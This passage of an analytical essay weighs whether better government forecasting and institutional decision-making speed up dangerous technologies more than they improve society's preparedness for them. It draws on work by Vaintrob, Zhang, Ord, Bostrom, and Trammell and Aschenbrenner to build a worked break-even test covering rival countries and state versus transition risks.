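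Unlike the weather, a rival can react to a forecast. If it learns what a government expects, it can hide or change its plans, which may make the forecast less accurate or start a race. Rivals can also create uncertainty on purpose. Saddam Hussein left some doubt about whether he had weapons of mass destruction, partly to deter Iran.

The measured gains therefore support spending on forecasts of frequent events that people can act on quickly, such as heatwaves, crop failures and seasonal disease. They are much weaker evidence about forecasts of wars or new technologies. The possible gains there are larger, but estimates of them depend mostly on guesses about whether leaders would listen.

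## Weighing faster technology against wiser institutions

A more capable government may prevent a catastrophe, but it may also build something catastrophic sooner. The benefit of making every institution more competent is about as uncertain as the benefit of faster economic growth. Reformers can make a good outcome more likely by choosing which institutions to help and which questions to forecast. As a rough test, a reform that brings a dangerous technology forward by five months is worthwhile only if it improves society's handling of that technology more than five months of ordinary progress would have. If a rival starts to race, the improvement has to be much larger.

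### Is competence enough?

*Disentangling "improving institutional decision-making"* (Lizka Vaintrob, 2021) distinguishes two aims that people who want better institutions often mix up. Value-neutral improvement, such as a new forecasting technique that any ministry can use, makes an institution better at reaching its goals, whatever they are. Value-oriented improvement either brings an institution's goals closer to the public good or strengthens only institutions whose goals are already good. For example, a parliament might create a committee to speak for future generations, or a charity might train forecasters only at disaster agencies.

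As a rough guide, Vaintrob proposed that

benefit = alignment with the public good × quality of decisions × other factors, such as power.

Suppose that, on an alignment scale from −1 to 1, a health ministry scores 0.8 and an agency that develops biological weapons scores −0.4. If a new technique improves each one's decisions by 10 points, the ministry does 8 units more good and the weapons agency does 4 units more harm. If the weapons agency is three times as powerful as the ministry, it does 12 units more harm, and the technique makes the world worse overall.

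Vaintrob also considered competition between institutions. A country with better decision-making is more likely to win an economic or military contest, and its victory could shape the future for a long time. Vaintrob thought such effects could be enormous, but so hard to predict that even their estimated direction might be wrong.

Linch Zhang, who had supervised Vaintrob's research, took the doubt further in an online discussion in 2022. Zhang argued that untargeted, value-neutral work on institutions has broadly the same effect as faster technology or growth. People cause almost all existential risk, so progress gives them new ways to destroy themselves as well as new protection. Zhang started from roughly even odds that more growth and science would help, and leaned towards expecting harm. If even a well-run government does little for the long-run future, and most other institutions make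 it worse, helping all of them get what they want is no more likely to help. Zhang was more hopeful about work that changes institutions' goals or helps only chosen institutions, perhaps including one side in a contest between great powers.

Sam Hilton had spent five years as a policy adviser in the British civil service, working on areas including nuclear safety and financial stability, according to CSER's profile *Sam Hilton*. Drawing on this experience, Hilton replied that a well-run government is clearly good for the long run, because skilled diplomacy helps countries avoid wars and bad management can lead to upheavals such as financial crises. A government is also a collection of many smaller institutions, so a reformer can pick the ones that matter most.

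Hilton had done this by running the secretariat of a parliamentary group that tried to get British politicians to consider future generations. In Hear This Idea's *Sam Hilton on Charity Entrepreneurship, Exploratory Altruism, and Longtermist Policy*, a 2022 interview, Hilton recalled that the first big policy success took about a year and a half and that others followed roughly once a year. This is a campaigner's account of their own work, but it suggests that targeted reform is at least feasible. Hilton mostly agreed with Zhang about the value of targeting, but was unsure whether forecasting research counts as targeted.

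Ian David Moss, of the Effective Institutions Project, suggested that well-intentioned people may get most of the benefit from publicly available tools, even if anyone is free to use them, because the tools spread through professional networks. He thought this was happening with Metaculus. The argument is much weaker now that anyone can buy an AI forecast for a few dollars. Moss also warned that an institution with few scruples has more options, which could give it an advantage over a well-meaning competitor.

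Hilton's case is strongest for disasters that no government wants. How well a government's aims match the public good depends on the question it is trying to answer. Even a selfish and aggressive government would want to avoid an epidemic at home, an accidental nuclear war or an AI system that nobody can control. Its neighbours gain when it gets better at preventing these disasters, but lose when it gets better at choosing weapons or judging when they are too weak to resist. Zhang's comparison with growth fits a general-purpose forecasting tool, which the same government can use both to prevent disasters and to threaten its neighbours.

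### Getting everything sooner

The comparison leaves open whether growth and science are good for the long run. Many people reason that progress has improved life so far and so should continue to. In 2014, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepted this for the next few centuries. He thought that most people underestimate how much progress helps. But the benefit comes from being richer and better equipped at any given date, and growth can't continue forever. Robin Hanson, the early promoter of prediction markets, calculated that if growth continued at 1 per cent of its present rate for 1 per cent of the Sun's remaining life, each atom in the galaxy would have to be worth about 10¹⁴⁰ times as much as the whole of modern society.

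Once progress has ended, people will live equally well whether it ended early or late. Christiano imagined replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. The nineteenth century would have been much more pleasant, but later events would have been the same, just a hundred years sooner. People create almost all the problems that could permanently ruin the future, so faster progress brings those problems forward about as much as it brings forward the ability to solve them.

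One reader objected that the timing of some dangers, such as asteroids and huge volcanic eruptions, doesn't depend on technology, and that a more advanced society would be better prepared for them. This is true, but the effect is tiny. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural disasters have less than a 1-in-870,000 chance of ending humanity in any given year. Even getting complete protection five months sooner would reduce the total risk by less than 1 in 2 million.

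Christiano concluded that changing the order of progress is about ten times as important as speeding up all of it. He also thought better decision-making is worth more than other gains in productivity, and preferred work on collective decisions to ordinary entrepreneurship. So someone who doubts the long-run value of progress can still share Shulman's enthusiasm for wiser institutions, as long as those institutions don't speed up everything else equally.

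In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord imagined all progress, including science, wealth and moral norms, arriving one year earlier. Whether this is good depends on what eventually ends human history.

For example, suppose life has a quality of 10 this year, improves by 1 each year, and ends after five years. The total is 10 + 11 + 12 + 13 + 14 = 60. If an asteroid sets the end date, moving progress forward a year raises the total to 11 + 12 + 13 + 14 + 15 = 65. If people instead destroy themselves once they reach a certain invention, moving progress forward also brings the end a year sooner, and the total falls to 11 + 12 + 13 + 14 = 50. Ord compares this second case to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer good song.

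Ord doesn't say which ending is more likely, but he argues that the historical evidence for progress, however good, can't settle the matter because all of it comes from before the end. If faster progress in general turned out to be harmful, he would consider advancing moral and institutional progress ahead of technology. Better government forecasting is a form of institutional progress, but a forecasting office that helps a ministry choose research projects also advances technology.

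### The danger of waiting and the danger of arriving

Extra time makes some risks larger and others smaller. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called the first kind state risks and the second kind step risks. A state risk lasts as long as society stays in a dangerous condition. If two countries keep nuclear missiles on alert and the chance of an accidental war is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance over a century is about 10 per cent. A step risk comes from a particular change, such as switching on the first AI system that can outwit its makers, and ends once the change is complete. Later writers usually call step risks "transition risks", as Goff (2025) does in a summary of the economic research.

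Delay always adds to a state risk, but it lowers a transition risk only if people use the time to prepare. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, he thought the state risks of waiting for AI were low compared with the transition risk of AI itself. This was a large part of why he considered faster computer hardware progress undesirable.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) sets out an argument for going faster. If very powerful AI arrives soon and is safe, it could help people get through other dangerous transitions, such as the spread of technology for engineering diseases. If it arrives late, people have to survive those transitions without it and then face the danger from AI as well. Ord has put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen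 man-made dangers, and 1 in 50 from other man-made dangers that he does not estimate separately. These total nearly 9 per cent, or about 0.09 per cent a year if the danger is spread evenly. An AI that removed all of it would therefore reduce risk by about 0.04 percentage points by arriving five months sooner. Going faster would lower the total risk only if it added less than that to the danger from AI itself.

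### How speed could make the world safer

Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later argued that the United States needs a lead in AI, found that faster technology can reduce the total risk even when each new technology makes the world more dangerous. Call the annual risk of catastrophe at each level of technology δ. The cumulative risk is

X = sum of (δ at each level × years spent at that level),

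and the chance of surviving forever is e⁻ˣ. Suppose the world must pass through a stage in which δ is 0.5 per cent a year. If this takes twenty years, the stage adds 0.1 to X and the chance of getting through it is about 90 per cent. If it takes ten years, the stage adds only 0.05 and the chance is about 95 per cent. A society that stopped in the middle of the stage would eventually be destroyed, because a constant risk repeated forever leads to disaster.

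In one example, Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a current risk of 0.1 per cent a year that rises by 2 per cent a year for a while. Jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of surviving forever from about 65 per cent to 65.7 per cent. By the same arithmetic, jumping five months ahead would raise it by less than 0.03 percentage points.

The result depends on the world eventually becoming safe. If it never does, catastrophe is certain and speed can only change when it happens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner can welcome acceleration in cases where Ord sees a loss because they consider only whether a catastrophe ever happens, whereas Ord also counts the years of life people enjoy before it.

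Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect safety to come from wealth. In their main model, technology A determines how much people could consume, and the government decides what fraction x they actually consume. The rest pays for safety, and

δ = constant × Aᵅ × xᵝ.

In the example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people keep their consumption the same, x halves. The risk is then 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2 of what it was, even though the technology is more dangerous. Rich people are willing to forgo the extra consumption because an extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. As a poor society grows rich, risk therefore rises at first and later falls.

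Survival is possible in this model only if the value of an extra dollar falls quickly enough as people get richer. A parameter γ measures how quickly it falls, and it must be greater than 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ to 1.5, which they consider realistic. Each doubling of consumption then cuts the value of an extra dollar by nearly two-thirds. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) adds some evidence that richer societies pay more for safety, including the sharp rise in spending on alternative energy research.

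Transition risks complicate the result. If people are going to carry out a series of dangerous experiments anyway, and each has the same chance of disaster whenever it happens, doing them sooner doesn't change the total risk. But haste may make each experiment riskier. If doubling the speed of research quadruples the annual risk, people face that higher risk for half as long, so the total risk doubles.

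Spending on safety can offset some of this, especially when one measure covers many experiments. For example, testing sewage for new diseases gives warning of an accident at any of several laboratories, whereas each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. The newest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is usually positive and "may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the best rate can be finite if haste makes transitions riskier, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

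These models apply poorly to an arms race because they assume that somebody weighs safety against consumption for the whole world. In the 2019 discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, which covered an earlier version, a commenter called Carl (almost certainly Carl Shulman) objected that a government that fears conquest may pay for dangerous weapons however rich its people are. In 2024 Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued that governments do far too little about existential risk even by ordinary economic standards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that policy may be this bad and that bad enough policy could reverse their result.

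Wealth can also be a reason for caution about a particular technology. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) considers AI that speeds up growth while the danger of extinction builds up. It finds that if the value of extra consumption falls quickly as people get richer, a government acting for everyone would accept very little of this danger, however fast the growth. The same assumption leads rich people to pay for safety in the other model, but here it leads them to refuse the technology. A world government could grow richer in general while holding back the most dangerous inventions, but competing governments find this much harder.

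Trammell and Aschenbrenner also model a scenario in which acceleration is disastrous, and it is the most relevant one for judging a reform. In this scenario, protection improves every year whatever else happens, so a given technology becomes less dangerous over time. People may survive forever if technology advances slowly enough for protection to stay ahead, but catastrophe becomes certain if it advances too fast for protection to compensate. Treaties, safety research and trust between governments may all take years to develop, however much money is spent on them. Yudkowsky made this assumption when he argued that safety research has to proceed one insight at a time.

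### A break-even test

A simple calculation can compare the two effects of a reform. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the quantities in it.

Suppose a society's handling of a dangerous technology has a score, which covers its laws, safety research, treaties and emergency plans. The score is H today and improves by w points a year anyway. If the technology arrives in T years, the score will then be H + wT. A reform adds ΔW points but brings the technology forward by Δt years, so the score on arrival is H + ΔW + w(T − Δt). The reform leaves the society better prepared if

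ΔW > w × Δt.

If w is 2 points a year and the speed-up is five months, as in the earlier estimate for a government that steers a fifth of a field's research, the society loses 2 × 5/12 = 0.83 points of preparation. A reform that adds 1 point, equal to six months of ordinary improvement, more than makes up for the loss, but one that adds half a point, or three months, does not. If the government brings a technology forward by two years by building a factory early, the reform has to add more than two years of ordinary improvement.

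If officials ignore a forecasting reform, it neither speeds up technology nor makes institutions wiser. If every agency became twice as likely to act on forecasts, both effects would roughly double and the comparison between them would come out the same. The result changes if some agencies act on forecasts more than others. When research managers follow forecasts and safety regulators don't, the reform mostly speeds up technology.

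How much the reform must improve institutions depends on where ordinary improvement comes from. If half of it comes from wealth and better tools that arrive along with the technology, only the other half is lost, and the reform has to deliver just 2.5 months' worth. If all of it comes that way, as in the simplest version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, any improvement is enough. The same is true if institutions are getting worse. A government that expects a treaty to collapse or a friendly rival to turn hostile has little reason to wait.

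The test also has to include the danger of waiting. Suppose a year of ordinary improvement cuts the risk from a new technology by 0.2 percentage points, so losing five months adds 0.083 points. Suppose the world also faces a state risk of 0.1 per cent a year, which the technology would end. Arriving five months sooner then saves 0.042 points. The reform only has to make up the difference of about 0.04 points, which is again about 2.5 months of ordinary improvement. If the state risk were above 0.2 per cent a year, arriving sooner would lower total risk even if the reform had no other benefit.

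Whether faster technology is worth the added risk depends largely on whose lives count. An extra 0.083 percentage points of risk to 8 billion people means about 7 million deaths on average. About 60 million people die each year, or 25 million in five months. If the technology would prevent just a third of those deaths, getting it five months sooner would be worth the risk to someone who cares only about people alive today, but not to someone who also cares about the generations that extinction would prevent. Better weather forecasts save too few lives to change either conclusion, which is a reason to judge weather forecasting separately from any effect on dangerous technology.

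### Rivals and reform in one country

The calculation so far treats the world as one society. When countries compete, Δt must be the change in the date when anyone first builds the technology. If a rival responds to a reform by speeding up, the technology may arrive another seven months sooner, and the reform then has to be worth twelve months of ordinary improvement. If both countries also cut precautions worth six months, the reform has to be worth eighteen months of ordinary improvement.

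Governments' responses to better forecasts can also delay a technology. Suppose two governments learn from a better forecast that neither is close to a breakthrough, and they relax enough that the technology arrives three months later than it would have without the forecast. The reform then passes the test even if it doesn't make them better prepared.

Reform in only one country raises the hurdle, because the country can handle the technology well only if it builds the technology first. Let p be its chance of being first after the reform. The test becomes

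p × ΔW > w × Δt.

If p is one half, a speed-up of five months calls for a reform worth ten.

A reform may also change who wins. If it raises the country's chance of being first by Δp, and the country was G points better prepared than its rival before the reform, the left side gains another Δp × G. If the reform raises the chance from 50 to 60 per cent and the country was a year ahead of its rival in preparation, the reform now has to be worth only about 6.3 months. If the country was a year behind, the figure rises to 10.3 months. This effect on who wins is the main argument for helping a responsible country get ahead, but it is fairly small unless the gap in preparation is large.

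| Case, with a direct speed-up of five months | Ordinary improvement the reform must exceed |
|---|---|
| Whole world reforms, nothing else changes | 5 months |
| Half of ordinary improvement arrives with the technology | 2.5 months |
| Waiting carries a state risk of 0.1 per cent a year | 2.5 months |
| One of two evenly matched countries reforms | 10 months |
| Rival brings the date forward another 7 months | 12 months |
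| Same, and both cut precautions worth 6 months | 18 months |
| Both relax, so the technology arrives 3 months later overall | None |

For some technologies, safety depends more on the worst-prepared country than on the best-prepared one. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* describes a possible level of technology at which civilisation is almost certain to suffer devastation unless people change how they govern themselves. One of his examples is a do-it-yourself method that would let anybody with basic training in biology kill millions. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* quotes his view that after such a discovery "it would be unacceptable if even a single state" failed to prevent its misuse. If the danger depends on the weakest country, a reform in another country adds nothing to the left side of the test unless it spreads, but the reform could still speed up the discovery.

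### Which reforms pass

Institutions that protect people and steer little research pass the test more easily. By the earlier estimates, when one government dominates the development of a weapon, choosing projects better speeds it up about fifteen times as much as it would speed up a technology that many countries are developing. The same forecasting method therefore has to improve safety about fifteen times as much in the weapons programme to pass. A health or disaster agency that uses forecasts to stockpile masks or plan evacuations speeds up almost no technology, so even a small improvement in its decisions is enough.

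Government offices share information. Vaccine planners can use a forecast of which viruses could cause the next pandemic to decide where to start, and a weapons laboratory could use it the same way. Reformers who choose a well-meaning ministry to do the forecasting therefore need to ask who else in the government will read its work.

The choice of questions can matter as much as the choice of institution. Forecasts of a technology's dangers, or of whether a rival would keep an agreement, are more likely to pass the test than forecasts that a weapon is feasible or estimates of which country is ahead.

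A government could ask its forecasters which safety measures would still work if a technology arrived five years early, instead of asking which research project would develop it first. The answer would help the government prepare for the technology without helping to speed it up. Forecasters have little proven skill at such long-range causal questions, so the government should prefer safety measures that it can easily reverse.

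Sharing a forecast between countries can raise or lower the safety gain needed to offset faster technology, depending on what the forecast is about. If one of two evenly matched countries keeps a safety reform to itself, the reform has to be worth ten months of ordinary improvement to offset a five-month speed-up. If both adopt it and the speed-up doesn't change, it has to be worth only five months, because whichever country builds the technology first will be better prepared. But if both also use the forecasts to choose research projects, they steer 40 per cent of the field between them and the technology arrives about nine months sooner, which cancels most of the gain from sharing. Governments therefore have good reason to exchange findings about accidents and ways to check on agreements, and to keep quiet about which lines of research look promising.

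Public forecasts are hardest to control in this way. A public platform can't give one government an unfair advantage, which answers Tomasik's worry about "a single national government", but it can reveal to everyone at once that a weapon is feasible. Its managers could publish questions about epidemics, wars and treaty compliance, and send the most sensitive technical questions to a smaller group that includes safety officials. Rivals may suspect that the private questions conceal a weapons programme, so this works best when the managers publish a list of the subjects they withhold.

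If a technology is only four years away, choosing projects better speeds it up by less than a month, so a reform needs to improve preparation only slightly to be worthwhile. But it has to work quickly. Laws, treaties and trained staff can take longer than four years, and a forecasting office that opens after the technology arrives can't help prepare for it. A government would gain more by getting existing forecasts to officials who can already act on them, such as the regulator who can stop a dangerous test.

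Agencies could start replacing the guesses in the test with evidence. Each time a forecast changed a decision, an agency could record whether the decision protected people, cancelled a project or sped one up, and by roughly how many months. After a few years, it would know whether its forecasts had mostly helped the people who build dangerous technology or those who work to keep it safe.
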